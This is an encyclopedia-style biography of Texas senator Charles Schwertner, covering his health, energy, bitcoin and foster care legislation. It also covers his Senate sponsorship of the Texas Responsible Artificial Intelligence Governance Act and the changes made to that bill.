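# Charles Schwertner: orthopedic surgeon, Texas state senator and Senate sponsor of the state's AI law

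## From orthopedic surgery to the Senate health committee, 1988 to 2020

Charles Schwertner is an orthopedic surgeon and Republican politician from Georgetown, Texas, just north of Austin. He served one term in the Texas House of Representatives, beginning in January 2011, and has represented Senate District 5, in central and east Texas, since January 2013. He was the Senate sponsor of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (the AI Act, House Bill 149 of 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, and he chaired the Senate committee that handled it. Before that, he worked mostly on health policy in the Legislature.

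### How the Texas Legislature works

Texas has a House of 150 members and a Senate of 31. They meet in regular session only in odd-numbered years, for at most 140 days starting in January. Between sessions, the governor can call them back for special sessions of up to 30 days on subjects the governor chooses. With so little time, many bills die because nobody schedules them.

The lieutenant governor, whom voters elect statewide and separately from the governor, presides over the Senate. Under Senate rules, the lieutenant governor appoints committee chairs and decides which committee receives each bill. The chair then decides whether the bill gets a hearing. Chairs serve only as long as the lieutenant governor wishes. When Lieutenant Governor David Dewhurst filled several chairs in July 2014, The Texas Tribune's *Dewhurst Announces Senate Committee Appointments* (2014) noted that his successor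 might change the appointments.

The member who files a bill is its author. When a House bill reaches the Senate, a senator who usually had no part in filing it becomes its Senate sponsor, who explains it, negotiates over it and defends it on the floor. A committee can send the full chamber a rewritten version, called a committee substitute. Members can then propose floor amendments. If the second chamber changes a bill, the chamber where it started must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor. If it refuses, negotiators from both chambers try to agree on one text, and both chambers vote again.

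### Pharmacy, medicine and a practice in Georgetown

Schwertner earned a bachelor's degree in pharmacy at the University of Texas at Austin, where he studied from 1988 to 1992, according to Vote Smart, a nonprofit that compiles politicians' biographies. He then went to the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston. Vote Smart lists "1993-2002" beside his medical degree, but those years include his residency, the supervised hospital training that follows the degree. According to the physician directory Doximity, he graduated from medical school in 1997 and was a resident in orthopedic surgery from 1997 to 2002.

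He then practiced at Georgetown Orthopedics in Williamson County. Vote Smart lists him as the practice's managing partner and a former president of the county medical society. He was still seeing patients when he became a committee chair in 2014.

He appears to be still practicing. A February 2026 flyer from DHR Health (2026), a physician-owned hospital system, lists a Charles J. Schwertner among its orthopedic surgeons in Brownsville, at the southern tip of the state and far from his district. The biography in DHR Health's *Charles Schwertner* doesn't mention the Senate seat, but the pharmacy degree, Galveston training and earlier Williamson County practice match the senator's. At the unveiling of a surgical robot there, the surgeon told González, in *Dr. Charles Schwertner Embraces Innovation at DHR Health Brownsville*, that he did not use robotic systems in his own orthopedic work but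 supported them in specialties where they could improve results for patients.

### Elections, 2010 to 2018

Schwertner first won office in 2010, when Dan Gattis was giving up House District 20, which then covered Williamson and Milam counties. Four Republicans ran for the seat, and all of them expected a runoff, according to The Texas Tribune (2010). Schwertner avoided one by taking 54.52 percent of the vote in the March primary (Texas Secretary of State, *Race Summary Report*, 2010). He had the support of the Texas Medical Association, the state's main doctors' organization, and in the last weeks he spent four times as much as either of his two nearest rivals. Local observers also told The Texas Tribune (2010) that he had an edge with the district's elderly voters, many of whom he had treated.

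Schwertner easily won the November election, with 44,901 votes to a Libertarian's 9,490, according to Ballotpedia's *Charles Schwertner*. Those totals give him 82.55 percent of the vote, although the page lists 89.56 percent. He took office in January 2011 and served on the House's public health and budget committees.

Senator Steve Ogden decided not to run again in 2012, and Schwertner entered the race for Senate District 5 during his first House term. In the primary, he beat Ben Bius by about three to one. Bius had taken nearly a third of the vote against Ogden two years earlier. The Texas Secretary of State's *Race Summary Report* (2012), the official canvass, gave Schwertner 182,554 votes in the general election, or 77.13 percent. Some biographies say that he won the seat with 72 percent, but that figure comes from an incomplete count of the primary. Community Impact's *Schwertner claims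 victory in Senate District 5 race* (2012) reported 72.42 percent with 205 of 293 precincts counted.

| Year | Contest | Schwertner | Nearest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | House District 20, Republican primary | 54.5% | Milton Rister, 23.0% |
| 2010 | House District 20, general | 82.6% | David Floyd (Libertarian), 17.4% |
| 2012 | Senate District 5, Republican primary | 74.5% | Ben Bius, 25.5% |
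| 2012 | Senate District 5, general | 77.1% | Jeffrey Fox (Libertarian), 22.9% |
| 2014 | Senate District 5, general | 65.0% | Joel Shapiro (Democrat), 31.2% |
| 2018 | Senate District 5, Republican primary | 75.1% | Harold Ramm, 24.9% |
| 2018 | Senate District 5, general | 55.3% | Meg Walsh (Democrat), 41.5% |

Schwertner's early landslides somewhat overstate his support, since no Democrat ran in 2010 or 2012. Once Democrats ran against him, his share of the vote fell, and in 2018 he won by about 14 points. A university inquiry into his conduct was open at the time, but Democrats also did well across Texas that year, so the result is a poor measure of how much the inquiry hurt him.

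### Chairing Health and Human Services

Dewhurst named Schwertner chair of the Senate Committee on Health and Human Services in July 2014, to replace Jane Nelson, who moved to the Finance Committee. The committee writes public health policy, oversees the state's health agencies and handles the rules for doctors and other health professionals. The job was unusually large for a first-term senator. It was also insecure, because Dewhurst had already lost his primary and would leave office in January. His successor, Dan Patrick, kept Schwertner in place, and Community Impact (2017) listed him as chair at the start of the 2017 session. He therefore led the committee through the 2015 and 2017 regular sessions and a special session in the summer of 2017.

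When he became chairman of the Senate health committee, Schwertner promised to reform Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, and to protect Texans from "the detrimental effects of Obamacare", in the words of the Texas Senate release *Senator Charles Schwertner named Chairman of the Senate Committee on Health* (2014). Alexa Ura (2014) reported in The Texas Tribune that the Legislature had cut family planning money in 2011 and partly restored it in 2013, leaving a patchwork of women's health programs that the committee now had to coordinate. The committee was also reviewing child deaths and looking for alternatives to the Medicaid expansion that the federal health law offered.

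In 2015 Schwertner also led the group of senators who drafted the health section of the state budget. It was the second-largest section, and according to a Texas Senate release, it totaled $74.9 billion in the chamber's first version.

One of his laws from that session, Senate Bill 239, addressed a shortage of mental health workers. Under the law, the state would help psychiatrists, psychologists and certain other professionals repay their student loans if they worked in areas that lacked mental health care. His best-known health laws came two years later.

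### Telemedicine: Senate Bill 1107

In 2017, Schwertner authored Senate Bill 1107, which settled a long dispute in Texas over when doctors may use telemedicine to treat patients they have never met. Telemedicine is medical care given remotely, such as by video or telephone.

Teladoc, a company founded in Dallas, sold remote consultations with doctors who had usually never met the caller. The Texas Medical Board, the state agency that licenses doctors, thought this was unsafe. In April 2015 it adopted a rule that generally barred doctors from prescribing to new patients without a face-to-face examination. The rule allowed a remote first visit mainly when the patient was at a clinic or similar site with another health professional present.

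Teladoc sued under federal antitrust law, arguing that most board members were practicing doctors and that the rule protected doctors like them from a cheaper competitor. Federal judge Robert Pitman blocked the rule in May 2015 while the case continued.

A doctor on the telephone cannot feel an abdomen or look into an ear, and may prescribe an antibiotic based on little more than the caller's guess. The Texas Medical Association shared the board's concern. But much of rural Texas had few doctors or none, and for a patient with a minor complaint, the alternative to a call was often a long drive, an emergency room or no care.

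Schwertner's bill came out of negotiations between the doctors' organizations and the telemedicine companies, and by the time it reached a vote the main combatants supported it. It dropped the requirement of a prior visit in person. A doctor can now take on a new patient in any of these ways:

- by live video;
- by reviewing material that the patient sends in, with or without a telephone conversation, as long as the doctor uses relevant images or medical records;
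- by another form of audiovisual technology that allows the doctor to meet the standard of care.

The standard of care, which is the test in a malpractice case, is the level of skill and caution that the law requires of a competent doctor. The act applies the same standard to remote and office visits, and the licensing boards may not set a higher one for telemedicine. This rule addressed the safety objection, because a doctor who cannot diagnose a problem properly over a screen has to see the patient or send the patient to someone who can, and is liable for getting that judgment wrong. The requirement of images or records addressed the narrower worry about doctors prescribing after only a phone call.

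The act is fairly permissive about technology. It puts the duty on the professional who uses the tool and sets few requirements for the tool itself, and the last item on the list leaves room for systems that did not exist in 2017. The one firm exception, that a doctor cannot use these provisions to prescribe drugs that end a pregnancy, reflects the Legislature's position on abortion rather than concerns about video quality.

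The act let doctors offer remote care more freely but did less to guarantee payment for it. Health plans could no longer refuse to cover a service solely because it took place remotely, but they did not have to pay the same price as for an office visit or cover consultations by telephone alone.

Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill in May 2017, and Teladoc dropped its lawsuit later that year. In March 2020, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, Abbott suspended some of the limits on telephone care so that doctors could take on new patients by phone.

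Schwertner also worked on another technology dispute, outside the health committee. In May 2016 Austin voters rejected a measure, backed by Uber and Lyft, to loosen the city's rules for their drivers. The next day, according to The Texas Tribune's page *Charles Schwertner*, he announced a bill for "consistent and predictable statewide regulation" of such services. A commentary on the same page warned politicians to be cautious about overruling voters. The bill that became law in 2017 was House Bill 100, which Schwertner sponsored in the Senate. It moved regulation of the companies from the cities to the state. Supporters said that drivers who crossed city lines all day needed one set of rules. Opponents, including Austin's leaders, objected that the state was cancelling a local vote.

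### Foster care and abortion: Senate Bills 11 and 8

Foster care was a more urgent problem in 2017. In December 2015, federal judge Janis Graham Jack had ruled that Texas violated the constitutional rights of children in its long-term care by exposing them to an unreasonable risk of harm. Caseworkers had too many children to look after, and some children were sleeping in state offices because they had nowhere else to go.

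Schwertner wrote Senate Bill 11, which expanded a model called community-based care. In each region that adopts the model, the state hires one organization to find and manage homes for foster children. The 2017 bill also made a large change by moving case management, which means planning a child's care and following up on it, to these contractors. State employees had done that work until then.

Critics, including some Democrats and child welfare advocates, called this privatization. They worried that a contractor might keep children in its own network when another home would suit them better, and that no one would be clearly responsible for failures. They also cited a company that had run an early version of the model in West Texas and quit in 2014 after losing money. Supporters cited the Fort Worth area, where a local nonprofit had done better, and argued that an organization with ties to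 a region could recruit foster families there more easily than an agency in Austin. The act restricted the contracts to nonprofits and public bodies and required safeguards against conflicts of interest. The state kept legal responsibility for the children.

Senate Bill 8 of 2017 divided the Legislature much more sharply. (Senate Bill 8 of 2021, which banned most abortions after about six weeks, is a different law, written by another senator.) Schwertner's original bill prohibited what its text called partial-birth abortion, a procedure that federal law already banned, and restricted the donation of fetal tissue. The House added two larger provisions. One required health facilities to have fetal remains buried or cremated. The other banned dilation and evacuation, the usual method of abortion in the second trimester, unless the doctor first caused the death of the fetus by other means. The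 Senate accepted the changes, and Abbott signed the bill in June.

Abortion providers sued, arguing that the ban would force patients to undergo an additional procedure that carried risks and had no medical benefit, and would make a safe and common method unavailable. The state and the bill's supporters called the method inhumane and said that doctors had workable ways to comply. A federal judge blocked the ban in November 2017, and it stayed blocked until the full federal appeals court for the region upheld it in August 2021. Another judge struck down the burial requirement in 2018.

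Schwertner remained on good terms with organized medicine despite all this. In February 2018, TEXPAC (2018), the political arm of the Texas Medical Association, endorsed him for reelection and cited his work as chair to improve access to care.

### The 2018 inquiry and the end of the chairmanship

In September 2018 a graduate student at the University of Texas at Austin accused Schwertner of sending her sexually explicit messages. His spokesman said he "categorically denies any knowledge of the accusations". The university closed its inquiry in December, concluding that the evidence did not support a finding that he had violated its policies or Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. Reform Austin (2019) reported that in January 2019 Schwertner asked Patrick by letter not to reappoint him as health chair. Patrick gave the post to Lois Kolkhorst, another Republican.

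Schwertner chaired no committee during the 2019 session. He was vice chair of Intergovernmental Relations and, according to Ballotpedia, also sat on Transportation, Agriculture, Veteran Affairs and Border Security, and Business and Commerce. He had been on Business and Commerce since 2015 and later became its chair.

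## The power grid and the Business and Commerce chairmanship, 2021 to 2025

Schwertner became a committee chair again in January 2021, when Patrick appointed him to lead the Administration Committee, a minor post. In 2019 the committee had dealt mostly with local issues, honorary days and the Senate's own business, according to The Texas Tribune's *Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick awards committee chair to Texas senator* (2021). In February 2021 a winter storm blacked out much of Texas, and electricity became Schwertner's main subject.

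### The February 2021 blackouts

The storm brought single-digit Fahrenheit temperatures, which are rare in Texas. Demand for heating rose while power plants froze or ran out of fuel. Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment, or generators disconnect to protect themselves and the whole system can fail. ERCOT, which operates the grid serving most of Texas, could import little power because that grid has only small connections to its neighbors, so it ordered utilities to cut customers off.

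The gas supply failed at the same time. Some gas wells and processing plants froze, and others stopped because utilities had cut off their electricity. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that many owners had never filed the paperwork to register their sites as critical, and some power plants then could not get fuel.

More than 4.8 million homes and businesses lost power. Community Impact's *Texas Senate passes bill mandating changes to state energy market* (2021) describes a University of Houston survey in which 69 percent of residents on the ERCOT grid said they had lost electricity and 49 percent of all Texans said they had lost running water. The state eventually counted 246 deaths, while a BuzzFeed News analysis cited in Insurance Journal's *Texas Senators Blast Regulator for Power Grid Winterization Loophole Lawmakers OK’d* (2021) put the toll at 700.

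Schwertner put much of the blame on regulators. The Public Utility Commission, the state agency that regulates electric utilities and oversees ERCOT, asked for $1.7 million after the storm to hire 16 more people. According to the Marion County Herald's *Head regulators out after winter storm debacle*, Schwertner said the request reinforced the argument that the agency had been "asleep at the wheel" before the storm. All three of its commissioners resigned.

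### Senate Bill 3

Schwertner filed Senate Bill 3 on 12 March 2021. He said it addressed "weak oversight, poor communication and a lack of coordination", Mekelburg reported in the Austin American-Statesman. The Senate passed it 31 to 0 on 29 March. The House passed a different version in May, and negotiators wrote the final text. LegiScan's *TX SB3* (2021) lists the votes of 30 May as 31 to 0 in the Senate and 142 to 0 in the House. Abbott signed the bill on 8 June.

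**Weatherization** means preparing equipment for extreme weather, for example by insulating pipes and adding heaters. The act requires the Public Utility Commission to write weatherization rules for power plants and transmission lines. ERCOT inspects the plants and lines and gives owners a reasonable time to fix any violation. If a plant repeatedly breaks down in bad weather, its owner must hire an outsider to assess the plant's preparations. The weakest part of the act turned out to be its requirements for gas facilities, which are overseen by the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator.

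Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and for power plants and transmission lines each day counts as a new violation. But a court can impose more than $5,000 on a gas producer only for the most serious class of violation. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2021), the Senate committee wanted to reserve the largest penalties for extreme cases, not paperwork errors.

**The outage alert** resembles the phone alerts police send when a child has been abducted. Many Texans got no warning in February that they might lose power for days. Now, when the Public Utility Commission or ERCOT reports that supply may fall short, the state's public safety department must confirm the report and tell the public that outages are possible.

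Texas power plants earn money mainly by selling electricity at wholesale prices that rise when supply is short. During the storm, regulators set the price at the legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, and it stayed there for days. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 3*, a emergency price limit takes effect once the price has been at the maximum for 12 hours within a 24-hour period, though generators can still recover reasonable operating costs above that limit. The act also requires ERCOT to buy enough backup power for extreme heat and cold. This backup must come from dispatchable plants, which can produce power on demand, and in winter they need enough fuel for several days. These terms favor gas over wind and solar, but they do not fund new plants.

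The Senate voted 18 to 13 to go further and charge wind and solar companies for some of the backup power. Kelly Hancock, the Republican who then chaired the Business and Commerce Committee, offered the amendment and called it a "small tweak" to smooth out market prices (The Texas Tribune, *Sweeping legislation to overhaul state’s electricity market in response to winter storm*, 2021). A wind and solar trade group called such charges discriminatory, and the final act left them out. The Senate version also banned household plans that pass wholesale prices through to customers, some of whom had received enormous bills after the storm. That ban became law in a separate bill.

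Senate Bill 3 relied mostly on mandates, along with some new market rules, and provided no money for the upgrades it required. The House had backed a $2 billion plan to help power companies pay for their upgrades, but it stalled in the Senate. Negotiators also dropped grants for backup generators at hospitals, nursing homes and water systems.

### The gap in the gas rules

Schwertner's original bill required every gas facility and pipeline in the state to weatherize. The final act covers gas production and processing sites only if they appear on a new state map of the electricity supply chain and the Railroad Commission has designated them as critical. Because another clause limits that designation to sites already prepared for a weather emergency, an unprepared company could avoid the duty to prepare. Lawmakers could defend the clause on its own, since it makes little sense to protect the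 power supply of a site that will freeze anyway.

The Railroad Commission's first draft rule let a company declare equipment nonessential and pay $150 for an exemption, according to KENS 5, a San Antonio television station. The state had until September 2022 to finish the map, and the commission then had another 180 days to complete its weatherization rules.

On 28 September 2021 the Business and Commerce Committee, which Schwertner chaired by then, questioned the commission's executive director, Wei Wang. "Your rule-making proposal sucks," Democratic senator John Whitmire told him. The San Marcos Daily Record's *Texas senators blast regulator for power grid winterization loophole* noted that the senators had approved both the loophole and the timetable a few months earlier. Schwertner was partly to blame because he wrote the bill and voted for the weaker final text, although his first draft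 did not contain the loophole.

The gas industry replied that power cuts had caused most of its failures, so the remedy was to keep its sites connected. The act makes that easier by requiring utilities to give critical gas sites priority. But a federal inquiry reported in November 2021 that frozen equipment had reduced gas production more than power cuts had.

The rule the Railroad Commission approved later that year still let some producers opt out. Officials told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram that state law set the $150 fee. Public Citizen, a consumer group that had criticized the first draft, called the final rule "a marked improvement" because certain critical facilities could no longer opt out. In 2022 the group objected to a proposal to exempt more small producers. The proposal would have left 78.4 percent of the state's daily gas production designated as critical. The Railroad Commission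 said at the time that 98 percent of facilities were complying with its weatherization rule.

ERCOT got through the freezes of December 2022 and January 2024 without ordering blackouts. That is encouraging, but neither freeze was as long or as severe across the state as the 2021 storm, and Texas had also added a lot of solar power and battery storage by 2024.

### Replacing Kelly Hancock

Patrick made Schwertner chair of Business and Commerce in the summer of 2021. His predecessor, Hancock, was still signing his newsletter as chairman the week Abbott signed Senate Bill 3. Texas Insider's *Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick statement announcing 4 new chairs* reported that Patrick then named four new chairs before a special session that began on 8 July, and moved Hancock to the Veterans and Border Security Committee. The announcement did not explain the move.

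The likely reason is a dispute over the storm's electricity bills. An independent monitor had found that ERCOT kept prices at the maximum for too long and overbilled energy companies by $16 billion. At Patrick's urging, the Senate passed a bill in March to reverse about $4.2 billion of the charges, according to The Texas Tribune's *Electricity repricing bill hits wall in House* (2021), but the House refused to go along. Hancock had publicly opposed the reversal, arguing that changing prices afterwards would destabilize the market. *Kremlin watching or Deciphering Senate Appointments*, a column in the political newsletter Quorum Report, says that Patrick fired him for it. The timing fits that account, but the column is opinion and does not quote Patrick.

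Schwertner was chairing the committee by 13 July, when it held a hearing on the new grid laws. Patrick kept him as chairman for the 2023 and 2025 sessions. The same Quorum Report column suggested that the insurance industry would be unhappy because it did not expect a doctor to judge its disputes fairly.

### What the chair controls

The committee handles bills on electric utilities, insurance, banking, technology and telecommunications, so it was a natural place for the AI Act, which regulates companies that develop or use AI systems. However, bills do not always go to the committee that covers their subject. Senate Bill 3 was about electricity but went to the Jurisprudence Committee.

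The chair decides whether a bill gets a hearing and, afterward, whether it gets a vote. The committee normally leaves a bill pending after witnesses testify, which gives the author time to negotiate changes, often in the form of a committee substitute. Senators know the chair can leave the bill pending until the session ends, so a chair who dislikes part of a bill can often get it changed without defeating the bill.

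Texas Policy Research's *Senate Committee on Business & Commerce* counts 583 bills referred to the committee in the most recent session and 234 voted out, or about 40 percent. Schwertner's opposition does not explain why all the others failed, because many legislators file the same proposal in both chambers and then pursue only one copy.

### Gas plants and the 2023 energy laws

By 2023 Schwertner had moved from requiring companies to protect existing plants to paying them to build new ones. His first proposal that year, Senate Bill 6, would have had the state finance up to 10,000 megawatts of gas plants to run only in emergencies. Critics said it would cost too much and discourage private investment. The Senate passed it, but the House did not.

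Senate Bill 2627, which he also wrote, became law instead and created the Texas Energy Fund. Voters approved the fund in November 2023. The plan was for $10 billion, of which the Legislature provided $5 billion in 2023 and another $5 billion in 2025. It has these parts:

- $7.2 billion for loans and completion bonuses for dispatchable plants on the ERCOT grid;
- $1 billion in grants for parts of Texas outside that grid;
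- $1.8 billion for backup power at places such as hospitals and water systems, which negotiators had left out of Senate Bill 3.

Loans run for 20 years at 3 percent interest, well below what a private lender would charge, and can cover up to 60 percent of a project's cost. The project must add at least 100 megawatts. Batteries do not qualify, although they can supply power quickly in a shortage. Supporters of the fund say a battery usually runs down within a few hours, while a winter emergency can last for days.

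Progress has been slower than the Legislature hoped. In August 2024 the Public Utility Commission picked 17 projects, totaling nearly 10,000 megawatts, for detailed review. Several developers later withdrew, citing rising costs and long waits for equipment. By late 2025 the commission had signed loans of more than $2 billion for roughly 3,000 megawatts. Some of those plants might have been built without the loans, so the total may overstate the subsidy's effect.

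The other major energy law of 2023, House Bill 1500, came from a review by the Sunset Advisory Commission. Its legislators and public members examine state agencies, usually every 12 years, and recommend whether to keep, change or abolish them. An agency closes if the Legislature does not renew it. Schwertner chaired the commission while it reviewed the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, and was then the Senate sponsor of the bill that carried out its recommendations. Together, these roles gave him unusual influence over the agencies he had criticized in 2021.

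House Bill 1500 renewed the Public Utility Commission and changed several market rules. Regulators were planning to pay generators extra for being available when power was scarcest, and the act capped the plan's net cost at $1 billion a year. Industrial customers had worried about the price, while gas plant owners wanted the income. The commission shelved the plan in December 2024. The act also ended the state's general renewable energy target and required new power plants that sign connection agreements from 2027 onward to be available at times of high risk or face penalties.

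### Privacy, the Senate's second-ranking post and bitcoin

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who later wrote the AI Act, also wrote House Bill 4 of 2023, the state's consumer data privacy law. The Senate passed it with changes in May 2023, and negotiators from the two chambers settled the final text before the session ended. The law lets Texans see, correct and delete the personal data that companies hold about them, and opt out of its sale. It took effect in July 2024.

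The privacy law imposes mandates on companies, but only the attorney general can enforce them, and consumers cannot sue. The attorney general must give a company 30 days to fix a violation before seeking a penalty of up to $7,500 for each one. The AI Act follows the same model, with 60 days to fix a problem and larger penalties. Businesses like this approach because it protects them from class actions. Its weakness is that enforcement depends on one elected official's time and interest. The attorney general filed the first lawsuit under the privacy law in January 2025, against the insurer Allstate, over driving data collected through phone apps.

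Schwertner's colleagues elected him president pro tempore of the Senate on 29 May 2023, and he held the post until 14 January 2025. The president pro tempore presides when the lieutenant governor is absent and is second in line to the governorship, after the lieutenant governor. The post is mostly honorary, and senators usually rotate it by seniority. Schwertner had far more control over legislation as a committee chairman.

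In 2025 he wrote Senate Bill 21, which created a state bitcoin reserve, and Capriglione sponsored it in the House. The act lets the state comptroller, its chief financial officer, buy any digital currency whose total market value has averaged at least $500 billion, a threshold only bitcoin met at the time. Supporters compared bitcoin to gold and called it protection against inflation. Opponents said a state should not put public money into something so volatile. The act makes the state an investor and does not subsidize private companies or require anything of them.

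The Legislature gave the reserve $10 million, a tiny amount compared with the Texas Energy Fund. In November 2025 the comptroller's office made the first purchase, investing $5 million in a bitcoin fund run by the investment company BlackRock. The acting comptroller was Kelly Hancock, who had left the Senate that summer.

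## The Texas AI Act in his committee, 2025

The AI Act was much narrower when it reached Schwertner's committee than when Representative Giovanni Capriglione first proposed it. In 2024 Capriglione circulated a broad draft, which he filed as House Bill 1709 on 23 December. It covered businesses as well as state agencies and targeted "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful discrimination that results from the use of an AI system. *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025), by TCAI, a group that campaigns for AI transparency, describes "aggressive pushback" from the technology industry and free-market groups. On 14 March 2025 Capriglione started again with House Bill 149, which mostly banned deliberate misuse and put few routine duties on companies. TCAI called the new bill largely limited to government AI, though several of its bans apply to everyone. The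 House passed it 146 to 3 on 23 April, and it reached the Senate the next day.

### From the hearing to the governor

The Business and Commerce Committee took testimony on 1 May and left the bill pending, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025). On 20 May it voted 11 to 0 for a committee substitute offered by Donna Campbell, a Republican senator and doctor. The committee recommended the bill for the local and uncontested calendar, which is meant for bills expected to face no opposition.

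Schwertner brought the bill to the floor on 23 May, ten days before the session ended. He moved to take it up, withdrew the motion, and returned to the bill after the Senate had passed two others. The Texas Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025) gives no reason for the delay. The Senate then adopted three amendments from Schwertner without objection and passed the bill.

The final vote was 31 to 0, according to LegiScan and the journal, which is the official record. The trade publication Privacy Daily reported 30 to 1. Its reporter may have confused the vote with the one on the next bill that afternoon, on renewable chemicals, which passed 30 to 1.

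The House accepted the Senate's changes on 30 May by 121 to 17, with two members present but not voting. Opposition had grown from three votes to 17. Abbott signed the bill on 22 June.

### What the Senate changed

The Senate kept the structure of the House bill but changed many of its details. Most of the changes came in Campbell's substitute.

| Subject | House version | Senate committee | Final law |
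|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "AI system" | Machine learning and related technology trained on data | Any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs | Same as committee |
| Advisory council | 10 members | Seven members of the public | Same as committee |
| AI in health care | Notice could go in forms that patients sign | Providers must tell patients by the first day of service, except in emergencies | Same as committee |
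| Banks | No special rule | Federally insured banks satisfy the discrimination ban if they follow banking law | Same as committee |
| Fixing a violation | Company must also notify the council and, if feasible, the person who complained | Company reports only to the attorney general | Same as committee |
| Entry to the testing program | Approval from the state's technology department | Approval also needed from any agency that regulates the business | Same as committee |
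| Public universities and hospital districts | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt from two bans on government AI |
| New duties for state agencies | Not tied to funding | Not tied to funding | Required only if the Legislature provides money |

The House version of the council included nonvoting legislators, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Bill (HB 149) establishing Artificial Intelligence Council*. The Senate removed them.

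The substitute also loosened the bill's changes to the state's biometric privacy law, which requires companies to get consent before they capture fingerprints, voiceprints or face measurements for commercial purposes. Under the House version, a company could not infer consent just because someone's picture was online, but the Senate added an exception for pictures people had posted themselves. The Senate also exempted AI systems built for security work, such as detecting fraud or identity theft. Companies may use biometric data to train AI without meeting the consent rule, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific person.

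Two smaller edits also favored developers. The House text let the attorney general ask a company under investigation for a description of its system's purpose, inputs and outputs, and the Senate text changed this to a "high-level description." The House text also banned chatbots "capable of" sexual conversation while imitating a child, if the developer acted intentionally, whereas the Senate text covers chatbots that engage in it. The second change matters because people can push many general-purpose chatbots into conversations that their developers tried to prevent.

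The health care change, by contrast, expanded the disclosure requirement. The House version required government agencies to disclose AI use. The substitute added a separate duty for "the provider of the service or treatment", which, as worded, includes private doctors and hospitals. Schwertner and Campbell had both practiced medicine, but the public record does not show which senator asked for the change.

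### Schwertner's three amendments

The first of Schwertner's amendments added a sentence to the section on constitutional rights. It describes the section as "remedial in purpose" and bars anyone from reading it to "create or expand any right guaranteed by the United States Constitution". The state can therefore use the section to enforce only existing rights.

The second defined "governmental entity" as a department, board, office or similar unit of state or local government, but excluded hospital districts and institutions of higher education. The bans on social scoring and on certain kinds of biometric identification use this term, so they do not apply to public universities or hospital districts. The rule on telling people that they are dealing with AI uses a different term, "governmental agency", which the act does not define. A hospital that uses AI in treatment still has to tell its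 patients.

The third amendment may matter most in practice. A state agency does not have to carry out a new duty under the act "unless money is specifically appropriated to the agency for that fiscal year". The agency may still use other money to carry out the duty. If it does not carry it out, it must say so in its next budget request and estimate the cost.

The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) put that cost at about $24.9 million through August 2027, including 20 new employees. Twelve would work for the attorney general, whose office also expected to spend $4 million a year on outside experts. The bill provided none of the money. Read literally, the amendment could even excuse an unfunded agency from telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, but it does not excuse private companies from anything.

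### How one section changed

Section 552.055, which Schwertner's first amendment changed, began as a rule about political speech. Capriglione's bill as filed defined "political viewpoint discrimination". The House committee's version, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), banned AI designed to limit people's political expression. It also barred online services from using AI to block, demote or "demonetize" people, except for speech that broke a service's published terms.

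On 22 April the House replaced all of this with one sentence, which prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the "sole intent" of impairing someone's rights under the US Constitution. The Senate committee did not change that sentence. Schwertner added his limit on the Senate floor, and the House accepted it.

The section is now very narrow. A developer with any other purpose, such as making money, can argue that impairing rights was not its sole intent. Most constitutional rights restrict governments, not private companies, so a social network that removes a post usually doesn't violate them. Schwertner's amendment makes it harder to argue that the act changed this.

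Several accounts did not reflect the change. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) still described limits on restricting political content and the House's 10-member council. Three days after the Senate vote, the Legislative Budget Board's note also listed political viewpoint discrimination.

### What the law does

The final act bans AI systems for certain purposes, and most of the bans depend on what the developer or user intended. Nobody may:

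- develop or deploy AI that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, other self-harm, violence or crime;
- develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group;
- develop or deploy AI with the sole intent of impairing constitutional rights;
- develop or distribute AI with the sole intent of making child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes, or intentionally offer a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while imitating a child.

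Two more bans apply only to government. Agencies may not score people on their behavior or personal characteristics if this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment, or violates their rights. They also may not use AI to identify people from biometric data, or from images gathered online, without their consent if this would violate their rights.

The act requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with AI, even if it is obvious. Health care providers must tell patients when AI is used in their care. The act does not generally require other businesses to disclose that a customer is talking to a chatbot.

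The act lets companies apply to test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the licenses they would normally need. The Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, runs this "sandbox" and can extend a test for good cause. Participants report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback. The state cannot waive the act's bans for them.

The governor appoints three of the council's members, and the lieutenant governor and the House speaker appoint two each. The council trains public employees, studies regulation and advises the Legislature, but it cannot write binding rules.

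**Enforcement.** As with the 2023 privacy law, only the attorney general can sue. After receiving a complaint through an official website, the office can demand information from the company. It must then give the company written notice and 60 days to fix the violation. A company that does not fix it faces these penalties:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers fixable;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that it considers unfixable;
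- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

The lowest penalty also applies to a company that falsely reports a fix or breaks its written promise to the attorney general. If a court finds that a licensed professional broke the law, the licensing agency can also suspend or revoke the license and impose a further penalty of up to $100,000, but only if the attorney general recommends it.

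The law presumes that a company used reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. A company is not liable if someone else misused its system, or if it found the problem through its own testing. Finding the problem through an internal review also protects the company if it substantially follows a recognized risk management framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

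The act also overrides local AI rules and adds AI to the checklist for Sunset reviews of state agencies.

### What Schwertner said

The written record contains little comment from Schwertner on the bill. The Texas Senate's journal prints his motions and amendments but no speech, and press coverage focused on Capriglione. No quoted remark from Schwertner about catastrophic risk or humans losing control of AI has been found from the hearing or the floor debate, though recordings may contain more.

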